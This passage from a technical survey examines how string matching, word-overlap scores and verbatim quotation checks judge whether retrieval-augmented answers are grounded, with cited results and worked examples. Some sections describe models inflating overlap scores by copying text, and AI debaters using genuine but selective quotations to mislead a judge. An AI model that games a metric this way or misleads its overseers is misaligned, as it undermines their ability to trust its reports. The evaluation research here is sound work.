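Rules can generate aliases that no database lists. In *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026), researchers blanked out the gold answer in 829 contexts and then searched for shortened forms, such as the last word of a name, an acronym or the year from a date. Of these contexts, 96 (11.6%) still contained at least one. The paper treats this as an upper bound on the aliases such rules can detect. The rules turn "Ridley Scott" into "scott", which also matches any other Scott.

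### Normalisation

Lowercasing and removing articles help with "The Netherlands" but cause false matches for some other answers. The band The Who becomes "who", which matches almost any passage about a person. "US" becomes "us", so adding it as an alias for "United States" makes the test accept "she told us". The blood group "A" becomes an empty string, which matches every text. Ning and colleagues avoid this last error by requiring a non-empty string.

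Removing punctuation can change a number's value. Without its decimal point, "1.5" becomes "15" and matches a passage containing "15". Without its minus sign, "-5" becomes "5". A developer can keep decimal points and minus signs in numbers, and capitals in short acronyms, but each exception brings back some of the mismatches that normalisation was meant to remove.

### Stemming and fuzzy matching

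Stemming cuts words to a common root, so "volcanic eruption" matches "volcanic eruptions". It doesn't help with aliases, dates or calculations. The widely used Porter stemmer also reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers", so a passage about one can match an answer about the other.

Fuzzy matching accepts strings that are similar enough. One method counts the single-letter changes needed to turn one string into the other. "Tschaikowsky" is two changes from "Tchaikovsky", and the longer word has 12 letters, so their similarity is 1 − 2/12, or 83%. "Hypertension" and "hypotension" are also 83% similar, but they mean high and low blood pressure, so a threshold that accepts the spelling variant also accepts the medical error. Numbers are worse, because "1914" and "1915" differ by one character.

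Another method compares whole words. For an answer a and a reference r, the F1 score is

F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in a + words in r)

It equals 1 if the two contain the same words and 0 if they share none. Bulian and colleagues give examples that no threshold can sort correctly:

| Reference | Model's answer | F1 | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.84 | No |
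| secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | Yes, as the question asks which teachers |
| infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | No |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0.00 | Yes |

The threshold that worked best on the training data agreed with the human raters on 83% of the test pairs. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried thresholds from 0.3 to 0.8 on 1,288 answers that people had judged. The correlation with the human judgements fell from 0.45 at the loosest threshold to 0.24 at the strictest.

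F1 also can't usefully compare a short answer with a whole passage. If both words of a two-word answer occur in a 100-word passage, the score is only 2 × 2 / 102, or about 0.04. The program has to compare the answer with short stretches of the passage, or ignore the passage's length and measure only how much of the answer appears in the passage. Either way, there are many chances for a near match by accident.

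The scorer in *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) combines several repairs. It accepts a response that matches a gold answer or alias, contains the gold answer with at most three extra words, or has an F1 of at least 0.8. The cap on extra words is sensible because a longer response has more room to mention the gold answer without giving it as the answer. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) examines 65 responses that passed a loose substring search but failed exact match, and finds that only five were correct. In 31, the string matched by accident, for instance inside another word, and the other 29 mentioned the gold answer without giving it as the answer.

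### Calculations and long answers

Ni and colleagues chose training contexts using a different rule for each type of answer. A text answer had to occur in the context. A numerical answer could also come from arithmetic on the numbers in the context. For yes/no answers they accepted every context, which avoids false negatives but filters nothing out.

The arithmetic rule would accept Mozart's age, but it can easily match an answer by chance. A passage with ten numbers contains 45 pairs, each with a sum and a difference, so the program compares the answer with up to 90 results. A small whole number will often be among them.

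The usual fix for full-sentence answers is to extract a short answer first or ask the model for one. The Jordan answer then becomes "1995", which the passage contains. String matching works well on short answers. *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025) instructed models to answer briefly, and a manual check of 200 answers found no case where a substring search for the gold answer misjudged correctness.

Extracting an answer requires finding where it ends. *Not One Belief* describes a Llama model that kept writing after its answer, so the answer ran straight into a formatting label. Cutting the text at that label changed between 9% and 19% of the scores in one task.

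Extraction also discards the rest of the model's response. Two panels reviewed 812 answers for Ning and colleagues. One panel found that the paragraphs supported the requested answer in 437 responses, but supported every factual claim in only 188. The other panel's counts were 451 and 191. If a developer extracts "1995" and finds it in the passage, the score will not reflect any unsupported claims elsewhere in the response.

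### Why copying scores higher

False negatives can distort comparisons between systems because they depend on how each system writes. Suppose two systems each give supported answers to 80 of 100 questions. The first copies all its answers from the passages and scores 100, because its 20 unsupported answers pass too. The second rephrases or calculates 20 of its supported answers, which fail, so only the other 60 pass. Even if all 20 of its unsupported answers also pass, it scores only 80.

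Exact match can reject most of a model's correct answers. In an answer-equivalence study, Kamalloo and colleagues tested InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chat-style model, with and without 64 sample questions and answers in its input. It scored 33.9% by exact match with the samples and 12.6% without, but 75.8% and 71.4% by human judgement. Most of the exact-match gap between the two scores came from the format of the answers. DPR, a system that copies its answers from passages, scored 45.9% by exact match, well above both InstructGPT scores, but only 58.8% by human judgement.

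The more lenient test, which searches the output for a gold answer, can also reverse the ranking of two models. On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues found that string matching put Fusion-in-Decoder slightly ahead of ChatGPT-3.5 (59.2% to 57.9%), but human judges put ChatGPT-3.5 ahead (73.0% to 68.9%).

The bias can affect conclusions that are not about answer style. Ning and colleagues compared two ways of predicting how much a further search would help an agent. A method fitted to earlier results had a smaller error than always predicting the average benefit when they scored answers by meaning, but a larger error when they scored by exact match. When they audited the labels, they could not rule out either result.

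A developer who uses inclusion scores to choose between systems will therefore tend to pick the one that copies most. If the score is also a training target, a model can raise it by quoting a phrase from the passage even when a calculation or a plain "no" would answer the question better.

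## Do word-overlap scores agree with human judges?

The inclusion test suits short answers, but models now often reply in whole paragraphs, which a passage almost never contains word for word. A long response can also be partly supported, which a yes/no result can't record. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 answered a question about where the band One Direction is from. It replied London, which its passage supported, and added Mullingar, which the passage did not support.

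Researchers therefore turned to graded scores that count the words a response shares with its passage. The best score agrees moderately with human judges, but it is higher for copied text and barely changes when a number is wrong.

### K-Precision and Knowledge-F1

K-Precision is the share of the words in a response that also occur in the passage. Knowledge-F1 is the F1 score from the previous section, calculated between the response and the passage, so it also depends on how much of the passage the response repeats. If the response has r words, the passage has p words and they have m words in common, then

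K-Precision = m / r

Knowledge-F1 = 2m / (r + p)

Suppose the passage reads: "The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. It opened on 4 March 1890 and is 2,467 metres long. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it." A model is asked when the bridge opened and writes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890." After normalisation, the passage has 25 words and the response has 5, all of which appear in the passage. K-Precision is 5/5 = 1, but Knowledge-F1 is only 2 × 5 / (5 + 25) = 0.33.

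The response omits the length and the designers, which nobody asked about, and this lowers its Knowledge-F1 by two thirds. Adlakha and colleagues proposed K-Precision because a good answer normally uses only part of its source.

Knowledge-F1 comes from work on chat systems. *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation* (Shuster, Poff and colleagues, 2021) used it to test whether a model was drawing on the text it had retrieved. A reply that just repeats the source text scores 100. Human replies scored 35.9 in one set of conversations based on Wikipedia and 5.2 in another set about films, where a model with no source text scored higher, at 6.6.

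The length of the sources could explain much of that gap. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that they average 27 words in the first collection and 215 in the second. A 20-word reply made entirely of source words could score at most 85 against a 27-word source and at most 17 against a 215-word source. The speakers also often went beyond their sources. The paper cites analyses in which more than 60% of human replies in collections like these were not fully supported by the source.

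### Agreement on question answering

Adlakha and colleagues tested Flan-T5, Alpaca, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. They gave each model 50 questions from each of three datasets, along with the passage or passages that hold the answer. Two annotators marked each response as fully, partially or not at all supported, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers excluded cases where the passage turned out to be irrelevant, which left 544 responses. Of these, 85.3% were fully supported, 9% partially and 5.7% not at all.

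They then compared the automatic scores with these labels, counting partial support as unsupported. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the responses. On this scale, 100 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and a negative value means the score tends to reverse the order.

| Score | Correlation with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 as judge | 55.0 |
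| K-Precision | 49.8 |
| K-Precision, discounting words from the question | 43.6 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 23.9 |
| Knowledge-F1 | −10.3 |

The comparison with GPT-4 probably understates how well K-Precision agrees with the human labels. The labels and GPT-4's verdicts both take only two values, so a perfect judge would reach 100. A graded score that gave every response a different value would reach only about 61, even if it separated the two groups perfectly. K-Precision gives many responses the same value, so its maximum is somewhere between 61 and 100.

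Adlakha and colleagues describe even the GPT-4 judge's correlation as only moderate. Some errors are hard for any word count to catch, because partially supported responses tended to follow the passage closely and change a detail. For example, one passage gives a dragonfly's average cruising speed as about 9.9 mph, but GPT-3.5 answered "about 10-15 miles per hour". Wholly unsupported responses were easier to catch because they were often short and made up. When asked when graphite replaced lead in pencils, Flan-T5 answered "1835", although according to the passage pencils never contained lead. If "1835" doesn't occur in the passage, K-Precision is 0.

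Adlakha and colleagues also warn that a model can get a perfect K-Precision score by copying out all the text in its prompt. They point out that such a model would fail their other test, which supplies an irrelevant passage and checks whether the model declines to answer, but a developer who computes only K-Precision would not notice the copying.

Explaining a refusal can lower a model's K-Precision. In one experiment, models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if the passages lacked the answer, and the scoring program treated that phrase as an extra passage so that refusals would pass. But Llama 2 often added an explanation for its refusal in words the passages did not contain, which lowered its score.

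Supplying more text can also raise the score. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored 65.5% when given the right passage and 81.5% when given eight retrieved passages, even though these included the right one for only 37% of the questions. Some of the other passages may have supported its answers, but eight passages also contain many more words to match by chance. On HotpotQA, where the retrieved passages were much better, GPT-3.5's score hardly changed.

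### Copied errors and reworded facts

Dziri and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion with BEGIN, a benchmark of about 12,000 replies from four older dialogue systems, one of them based on GPT-2. Annotators found that the source fully supported only 23.5% of the replies, while 70.1% contained something unsupported and 6.4% were too generic to judge (for example, "Hello there!").

Dziri and colleagues found that the typical supported reply scored higher than the typical unsupported one on every overlap and similarity metric they tested, but the ranges overlapped heavily. To see what affected the scores, they sorted the replies by the average length of the stretches copied from the source. Unsupported replies with long copied stretches scored higher on average than supported replies worded differently from the source.

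A system can make a false statement out of words from its source. In one example, the source mentions that Ringo Starr and George Carlin narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and, separately, that *Pokémon* has over 750 episodes. The system replied that *Pokémon* "was created by Ringo Starr and directed by George Carlin".

The metrics also did worse with long sources. In the two collections whose sources average 215 and 271 words, supported replies scored almost the same as unsupported ones.

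These results are compatible with K-Precision's good performance. BEGIN came out two years before K-Precision and tested F1 instead. F1's length penalty explains some of the trouble with long sources, but not all of it, because metrics based on meaning had the same trouble. The kind of text also matters. An answer to a factual question mostly restates the passage, so a word from outside the passage is a reasonable sign that the answer may be unsupported. Chat replies rephrase and add small talk, so new words are normal even when the source supports the reply.

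As with the inclusion test, a pass is also weaker evidence of support when more of the responses are unsupported. If a cut-off passed 90% of supported responses and 30% of unsupported ones, about 5% of the passing responses would be unsupported with the proportions Adlakha and colleagues found. With BEGIN's proportions, ignoring generic replies, about half would be unsupported.

A word-overlap score is harder to validate when nearly every response is supported. Adlakha and colleagues' correlations depend on only about 80 responses that were not fully supported. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), annotators rated a working system's answers 4.78 out of 5 for faithfulness on average, which left little variation to compare any metric against.

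### One wrong word

Overlap scores give every word the same weight, although a few words carry most of the meaning, as Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) note in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models*. The Forth Bridge passage shows the effect:

| Response | Supported? | K-Precision |
|---|---|---|
| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. It opened on 4 March 1890. | Yes | 13/13 = 1.00 |
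| The Forth Bridge is a railway bridge in Scotland. It opened on 4 March 1980. | No | 12/13 = 0.92 |
| The Forth Bridge is not a railway bridge in Scotland. It opened on 4 March 1890. | No | 13/14 = 0.93 |
| The Forth Bridge is 1890 metres long. | No | 6/6 = 1.00 |
| This Scottish rail crossing dates from the nineteenth century. | Yes | 0/8 = 0.00 |

A year that is wrong by 90 years lowers the score by 0.08, and the word "not" lowers it by 0.07. In a 100-word response, either error would lower the score by about 0.01. The false length doesn't lower the score at all, because "1890" occurs elsewhere in the passage, while the supported paraphrase scores zero.

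A stricter cut-off doesn't help. Any cut-off that rejects the response with "1980" would also reject the first response if it said "rail" instead of "railway", because both have 12 matches out of 13.

### Ranking systems that paraphrase

Because word-overlap scores favor copying, they can change which system looks best. In *Highlight & Summarize*, Cherubin and Paverd (2025) designed a question-answering system that users can't easily manipulate. One component picks out stretches of the retrieved documents, and a second writes an answer from those stretches without seeing the question. They compared several versions with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation on the same documents. They measured K-Precision against a reference passage and had a model judge choose between pairs of answers. They then converted the judge's choices into Elo ratings, in which higher is better.

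| System | K-Precision, RepliQA | Elo, RepliQA | K-Precision, BioASQ | Elo, BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 0.76 | 1104 | 0.55 | 1197 |
| Structured | 0.70 | 1105 | 0.37 | 1181 |
| Span | 0.69 | 1170 | 0.19 | 854 |
| Baseline | 0.69 | 1145 | 0.37 | 1099 |
| Two Steps | 0.69 | 1098 | 0.35 | 1104 |

RepliQA contains questions about invented people and events, which models can't answer from memory, and BioASQ contains biomedical questions. The ordinary system had the highest K-Precision on both. On RepliQA, however, the judge clearly preferred two of the alternatives. On BioASQ, the judge also ranked the ordinary system first, but Structured came close despite a much lower K-Precision. A separate judge of correctness slightly favoured Two Steps over the ordinary system, by 95% to 94% on RepliQA and 89% to 86% on BioASQ.

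Cherubin and Paverd attribute the disagreement to the ordinary system repeating more of the passage's wording, while theirs paraphrases. The judges weren't human, and they rated correctness and general preference, not whether the passage supported the answers, so the disagreement doesn't prove that K-Precision was wrong about grounding. K-Precision and the judges did agree about clear failures. On RepliQA, both put two further versions, built on a small older model, at the bottom.

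### Results on newer models

K-Precision still agrees fairly well with human judges on later models. Dutta, Dhamecha and Shivaswamy (2026), in *On Improving Faithfulness of Podcasts from Documents*, had language models turn documents of 2 to 50 pages into podcast scripts. Ten annotators rated 328 speaking turns for faithfulness. K-Precision had a Pearson correlation of 0.43 with their ratings (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.63 for a GPT-4o judge. K-Precision's correlation also varied more, from 0.24 on financial documents to 0.54 on policy documents, while the judge's stayed between 0.59 and 0.68.

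It is a little surprising that K-Precision did this well, because a 50-page document contains most everyday words somewhere. Knowledge-F1 reached only 0.14. When the source length p is much larger than the response length r, the Knowledge-F1 score is roughly 2m/p, where m is the number of matching words, so a response can raise its score just by being longer.

Overlap scores that use gold answers instead of passages also agree less with human ratings when answers are long. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, collected human ratings of answers from Llama 3.1 8B. The correlation between those ratings and ROUGE-1, another word-overlap score, was 0.629 for short answers but 0.235 for long ones. The correlation for a model judge fell less, from 0.815 to 0.658.

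One possible fix is to match words by meaning, using a model's numerical representations of them, so that "rail" can match "railway". *MTRAG* (2025), a benchmark of multi-turn conversations, reports that this version of K-Precision correlates well with human ratings of faithfulness for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. But for the same kind of score, Adlakha and colleagues found a correlation of 23.1 and Dutta and colleagues found 0.16, both well below the correlations for plain K-Precision.

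All these newer results concern models released in 2024. If the models of late 2026 make fewer and subtler unsupported claims, word overlap will be worse at detecting them.

Unreliable word-overlap scores can also distort research on hallucination detection. Some researchers use word overlap to label answers as hallucinations, then test automatic detectors against those labels. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that this makes the detectors look better than they are. When a model judge supplied the labels instead, every detection method's measured performance dropped steeply.

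Applying a cut-off to a weak score can produce a misleading percentage. Morales, Hegde and Syed (2026), in *Analyzing Public Discourse on Urbanism*, built a system that answers questions about cities from YouTube comments. They counted a response as grounded if its word overlap with any retrieved comment reached 0.15. On the same 20 questions, the grounded share was 10%, 25% and 35% in three runs. They conclude that the low figures mostly reflect paraphrasing and should not be read as a hallucination rate. When the language model is unavailable, their system builds a response out of copied comments instead. They warn that this inflates the overlap scores, so the system could appear better grounded during an outage.

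## What does an exact quotation from the source prove?

Word-overlap scores have trouble with long answers because a model can word an answer in many ways. The verbatim check avoids this by searching the source only for the words that the model quotes beside each claim. A match on a whole sentence proves that the sentence is in the source, and a reader can go straight to it. A match on two or three words proves much less, because short phrases often match by chance.

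The program doesn't check the claim, so a genuine quotation can accompany a false claim. Suppose a guideline contains these three sentences: "Doctors should not give the drug to children. It lowered blood pressure in two small trials. A later trial with 9,000 patients found no effect." All the quotations below pass.

| Model's claim | Quotation | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors can give the drug to children. | "give the drug to children" | The quotation starts just after "not". |
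| The drug lowers blood pressure. | "It lowered blood pressure in two small trials." | The next sentence reports a larger trial that found no effect. |
| The drug is safe for adults. | "A later trial with 9,000 patients found no effect." | The trial measured blood pressure, not safety. |

The claims about children and blood pressure rest on selective quotation, in which the words are genuine but the surrounding text reverses their meaning. Requiring models to quote complete sentences would prevent the error about children but not the one about blood pressure. Someone who reads only the claim and the quotation would probably notice that the safety claim has no support, but would be less likely to notice the other two errors without seeing the surrounding text.

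### Fourteen models quoting clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues measured how often quotations pass the check and how often the passing ones support the claim. They used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association. GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. One was factual, one described a patient, and one was about how to discuss the topic with a patient. Another model selected the relevant guideline sections once, and all 14 models answered from that selection, so differences between them don't come from the search step. The researchers told the models to answer in two or three short sentences, with a short word-for-word quotation after each clinical claim.

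A program looked for each quotation in the section the model had cited. A model judge then received the question, the claim and the passing quotations, and decided how much of the claim they supported. Both of the resulting rates cover only claims with at least one passing quotation:

- **Strict:** the share of these claims for which the quotations support every point.
- **Lenient:** the share for which the quotations support all or part of the claim. A claim fails if the quotations support none of it or contradict any of it.

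| Model | Quotations that pass | Strict | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1% | 79.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 76.9% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.2% | 73.8% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 99.8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 99.7% | 66.9% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 94.5% | 62.4% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.8% | 60.5% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 69.0% | 44.1% | 83.1% |
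| GLM-5.2 | 97.6% | 40.3% | 98.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 38.5% | 99.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 78.8% | 38.2% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.0% | 37.8% | 99.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.2% | 36.2% | 87.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.1% | 33.8% | 99.4% |

Every quotation from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 passed the verbatim check, yet the strict rate was 73.5% for one and 37.8% for the other. A developer who looked only at that check would think the two models equally good. The strict and lenient rates can also overstate the performance of a model that often fails to quote. GPT-4.1 mini made 570 claims, but only 207 had a passing quotation, and its quotations fully supported only 13.2% of all 570.

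Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotation didn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation gives the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. Less often, a model overstated its source, for instance by turning "may consider" into "should" or by applying advice for people with diabetes to everyone. The judge found only two outright contradictions among 7,049 claims.

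The missing details were usually somewhere in the guideline. For claims that went beyond their quotations, Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the sections again for supporting passages. It found them for 316 of 345 such claims by Claude Opus 5, and those passages also passed the verbatim check. Counting them raises the share of all Claude's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. So a low strict rate mostly means that the model quoted too little rather than that it made things up.

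The instructions were part of the problem because they asked for a "short" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim, the strict rate rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points and the quotations became about a quarter longer. Longer claims are also harder to support fully. For Claude Opus 5, the strict rate was 59.3% for claims under 25 words and 28.1% for claims of 35 or more. But GPT-5.4 did better at every length, so length explains only part of the difference between the two models.

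The exact percentages depend on the judge. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, the strict rate fell to 65.9% for GPT-5 mini and 29.6% for Claude Opus 5. It matters more for selective quotation that the judge never saw the surrounding text. If a model had quoted a recommendation and left out the exception in the next sentence, the claim could have passed both the verbatim check and the strict standard. The near absence of contradictions therefore doesn't show that selective quotation was rare.

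### Genuine quotations that fail

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, ran the check on a far larger collection. A model read Chinese encyclopedia entries on about 410,000 tropical plants, aquatic species and exotic pets. It recorded traits such as adult size, light needs and toxicity, nearly always with a short quotation as evidence. A database query then searched the entries for 5,427,588 quotations and found 90.12% of them.

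Many of the 536,231 failures were not fabrications. In 198,840 of them, the trait was the species' status under CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species. Wang explains that the evidence for this trait comes from a separate database field, but the query searched only the prose of the entry. Without this trait, the match rate is 93.49%.

The way the database stores text caused other failures. It keeps entries in JSON, which encloses each piece of text in double quotation marks and puts a backslash before any double quotation mark inside it. The phrase `the "lace" fern` is stored as `the \"lace\" fern`, so an accurate quotation no longer matches. A developer can avoid both problems by converting the text back to its normal form and then searching the field that the quotation came from.

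Wang doesn't count how many failures had each cause. Outside the CITES trait, 337,391 quotations failed, and some of these may be altered or invented. But the pipeline had already discarded 1,025,226 candidate records because their quotations were not in the source. The stored quotations had all passed that filter, so the later query must have searched different text or searched it in a different way. This makes it hard to interpret either number as a rate of fabrication.

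Wang read 100 records and judged that the quotations supported the recorded traits in all of them. That is much better than any strict rate in the clinical study, but the task was easier because each record contains a single value, such as a temperature range, while a clinical sentence may make several points. Wang was also the only rater, founded the encyclopedia, and left safety-sensitive traits, such as toxicity, out of this sample.

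Even a perfect result would only connect the trait to the encyclopedia entry. Another language model wrote the entries. If it described a poisonous plant as harmless, a quotation of that mistake would pass the check as evidence that the plant is harmless.

### Exact and fuzzy matching

A check that requires identical characters rejects many accurate quotations. In the clinical study, 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched exactly. Another 23.9% matched once the program ignored differences in case, spacing, dashes and reference markers.

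If the test removes all punctuation before matching, a quotation can pass even when it reverses the source's meaning. Suppose a source reads "Is there a ban? No. Smoking is allowed outside." In lower case and without punctuation, it contains the words "no smoking is allowed outside", so a model could quote those words and pass the test.

Ellipses cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if at least two fragments of ten or more characters appeared in the section in their original order. "Doctors should … give the drug to children" would therefore pass even if the ellipsis replaced "not". In their study, at most 7.3% of any model's quotations passed under this rule.

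A looser option is fuzzy matching. Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications*, used it on facts that Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted from 2,000 papers, such as which atmospheric component a climate model uses. Exact matching would have been a poor fit, because their instructions told the model to replace words like "it" in its evidence with the full name. They tried three similarity thresholds:

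| Threshold | Evidence that fails | Evidence that fails, leaving out tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.74% | 1.44% |
| 75% | 6.79% | 1.04% |
| 70% | 6.14% | 0.63% |

Lowering the threshold from 80% to 70% made much less difference than leaving out tables and figures. Gemini read the PDF files, but the check searched text that another program had extracted from them, and tables often appeared differently in the two. Acharya and colleagues call the failures hallucinations, although they attribute a large part of them to this mismatch.

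In the full system, the evidence check removed 1,014 facts, 835 of which a model judge rated correct. Without the check, the final collection had 845 more facts, and the share rated correct stayed at 98.96%. But the judge received only each fact and its evidence, so it could rate a fact correct because an invented passage supported it. The check let readers find the evidence in the paper, a benefit that this measure of correctness doesn't capture.

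Li, Burre and colleagues (2026), in *EVIGEN*, set a higher threshold for a system that reads patients' medical records. It predicts death within a year of leaving hospital, or a later diagnosis of autism or ADHD, and quotes clinical notes to explain each prediction. Their check slides the shorter text along the longer one and scores the best position:

similarity = 100 × (characters that match in order) / (length of the shorter text)

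A quotation passes if its match score is 90 or above. Li and colleagues chose this threshold to allow for small differences in punctuation and spacing, but it also allows a model to drop a short word. "Doctors should give the drug to children" is 40 characters long. If the source has "should not give", the best alignment matches 36 of them, so the altered quotation scores 90 and passes.

Dropping "not" and the space after it removes four characters, so a quotation of n characters still scores at least 100 × (n − 4) / n. At a threshold of 90%, any quotation of 40 characters or more can lose a "not" and pass. The minimum falls to 20 characters at a threshold of 80%, 16 at 75% and 14 at 70%. As with short answers, wrong numbers pass even more easily. A developer can keep the tolerance for formatting and still require every number and negation in the quotation to match exactly.

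### Accurate quotations and wrong answers

Li and colleagues reported separate results for quoting and reasoning. Each explanation contained five quotations and passed the first stage only if all five matched the notes they cited. If each quotation had a 94% chance of matching, independently of the others, only about 73% of explanations would pass. A model judge then checked whether the reasoning followed from the quotations and added no new facts.

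Quoting more accurately did not necessarily mean reasoning better. On the ADHD records, 70.1% of Llama 3.1 8B's explanations passed the quotation stage, but the judge approved the reasoning in only 38.0% of those. Fewer of Qwen3-32B's explanations passed (59.7%), yet the judge approved the reasoning in 99.8% of the ones that did.

In an earlier study, *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro to quote a document and then classify it, for example by whether it supports a scientific claim. They used 300 items from each of five datasets and compared the quotations with evidence that human annotators had marked. A response counted as a quoting failure only if a substring search found no valid quotation in it. The F1 scores below measure how closely GPT-4's quotations overlapped with the annotators' evidence.

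| Dataset | Task | Quoting failures | F1, correct predictions | F1, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 2.0% | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| SciFact | Checking scientific claims | 0.3% | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| WikiAttack | Finding personal attacks | 0.0% | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Evidence Inference | Comparing medical treatments | 40.3% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| HealthFC | Checking health claims | 15.3% | 0.37 | 0.29 |

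On the first three datasets, GPT-4 almost always produced a genuine quotation, even when its prediction was wrong, so the verbatim check would have caught hardly any of those errors. The high failure rates on the other two datasets came from GPT-4 Turbo, which Elbakian and Carton used for the longer documents.

Wrong predictions usually came with the wrong quotations, and Elbakian and Carton found that the models more often quoted misleading extra text than missed the key evidence. Some of this link may come from how the datasets were designed. If a comment isn't an attack, the annotators marked no evidence in it, so a model that wrongly calls it an attack and quotes it automatically gets a low score for the quotation. The link was also weaker for some models and datasets. On HealthFC, the difference between GPT-4's quotation scores for right and wrong predictions was not statistically significant,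 and Gemini's scores for the two were almost the same on three of the five datasets.

Asking for quotations before the prediction helped with long documents. Compared with the same prompt without quotations, accuracy rose by 6 to 8 percentage points on Evidence Inference and 3 to 5 on HealthFC. On the other three datasets the changes were small and mostly negative.

### Verified quotations in AI debates

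Researchers have also used the verbatim check to help a judge who can't read the source. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two AI debaters argued for different answers to a question about a story that only they could read. A program searched the story for each quotation, ignoring case and punctuation, and labelled it verified or unverified in the transcript. The debaters' instructions called this program an "external fact checker", although it checked only wording.

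*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) used a similar system and explained the labels to the judge. The judge was told that verified quotations were direct string matches from the article, and not to trust unverified quotations or any in ordinary quotation marks. This warning protects the judge from invented quotations, but a debater defending the wrong answer can also find genuine sentences that seem to help its case, so the verified label doesn't show which side is right.

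The questions in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) made selective quotation a particular risk. The instructions to debaters described the questions as hard to answer from a small quotation but easy for someone who understands the full story, and limited the quotations in each argument to under 250 words. An opponent who has read the story can quote the sentence that the other side left out, which a string search can't do. This helps only if the judge changes its mind after seeing the missing context, and the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that some judges don't.

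## What does a match mean when the model wrote the justification?

In the verbatim check, the model chooses the quotation but can't change the source. When a program looks for the model's answer in the model's own justification, the model has written both strings, so it can pass with any answer, right or wrong, by repeating it. A match shows only that the model mentioned its answer in the justification.

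Suppose a passage reads: "In 1418 the cathedral held a competition to design its dome. Brunelleschi won, and the builders followed his design." Someone asks a model who designed the dome, and it answers "Brunelleschi".

| Justification | Contains the answer? | Gives a reason from the passage? |
|---|---|---|
| Brunelleschi won the competition in 1418, and the builders followed his design. | Yes | Yes |
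| The designer was Brunelleschi, so the answer is Brunelleschi. | Yes | No, it repeats the answer |
| Brunelleschi carved his signature inside the dome. | Yes | No, it invents a fact |
| The winner of the 1418 competition designed the dome. | No | Yes |

The first three justifications pass, and the fourth fails even though anyone with the passage could use it to find the answer. The invented signature is worse than the repetition, because a reader without the passage would take it for evidence. If the model had answered "Ghiberti" instead, it could have put that name in the second and third justifications and still passed.

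*OThink-SRR1* (Liang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the question asks for the 1900 population of the city in the same county as an airport in Arizona. An earlier system, ReSearch, found the sentence "By 1900, 7,531 people lived in the city" but answered "Tucson". Its reasoning had already named Tucson as the city, so the wrong answer passes a string match against that reasoning.

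Searching the justification for the gold answer is slightly more informative than searching for the model's own answer, because the model doesn't choose the gold answer. But a match shows only that the model mentioned the right answer, which it may remember from training, so the search is closer to a test of whether the answer is correct than of whether the evidence supports it.

### Before or after the answer

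A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the justification comes after the answer, it can't have influenced the answer. A match is then almost automatic, because the model writes the justification to fit an answer it has already given.

When a model writes its justification before its answer, it may have drawn the answer from the justification, or it may have recalled the answer first and written reasoning that leads to it. The *InstructRAG* rationales described earlier are an extreme case of the second, because the model that wrote them already had the gold answer.

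A developer can make it more likely that the answer came from the justification by removing other sources the model could use. In OThink-SRR1, the system that Liang and colleagues built, the model summarises the documents from each search and the program then deletes them. The model is left with only its summaries and what it learned in training. Deleting the documents doesn't make the summaries more accurate, and if a summary contains an invented fact, the model can no longer check it against the document.

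### Label leakage

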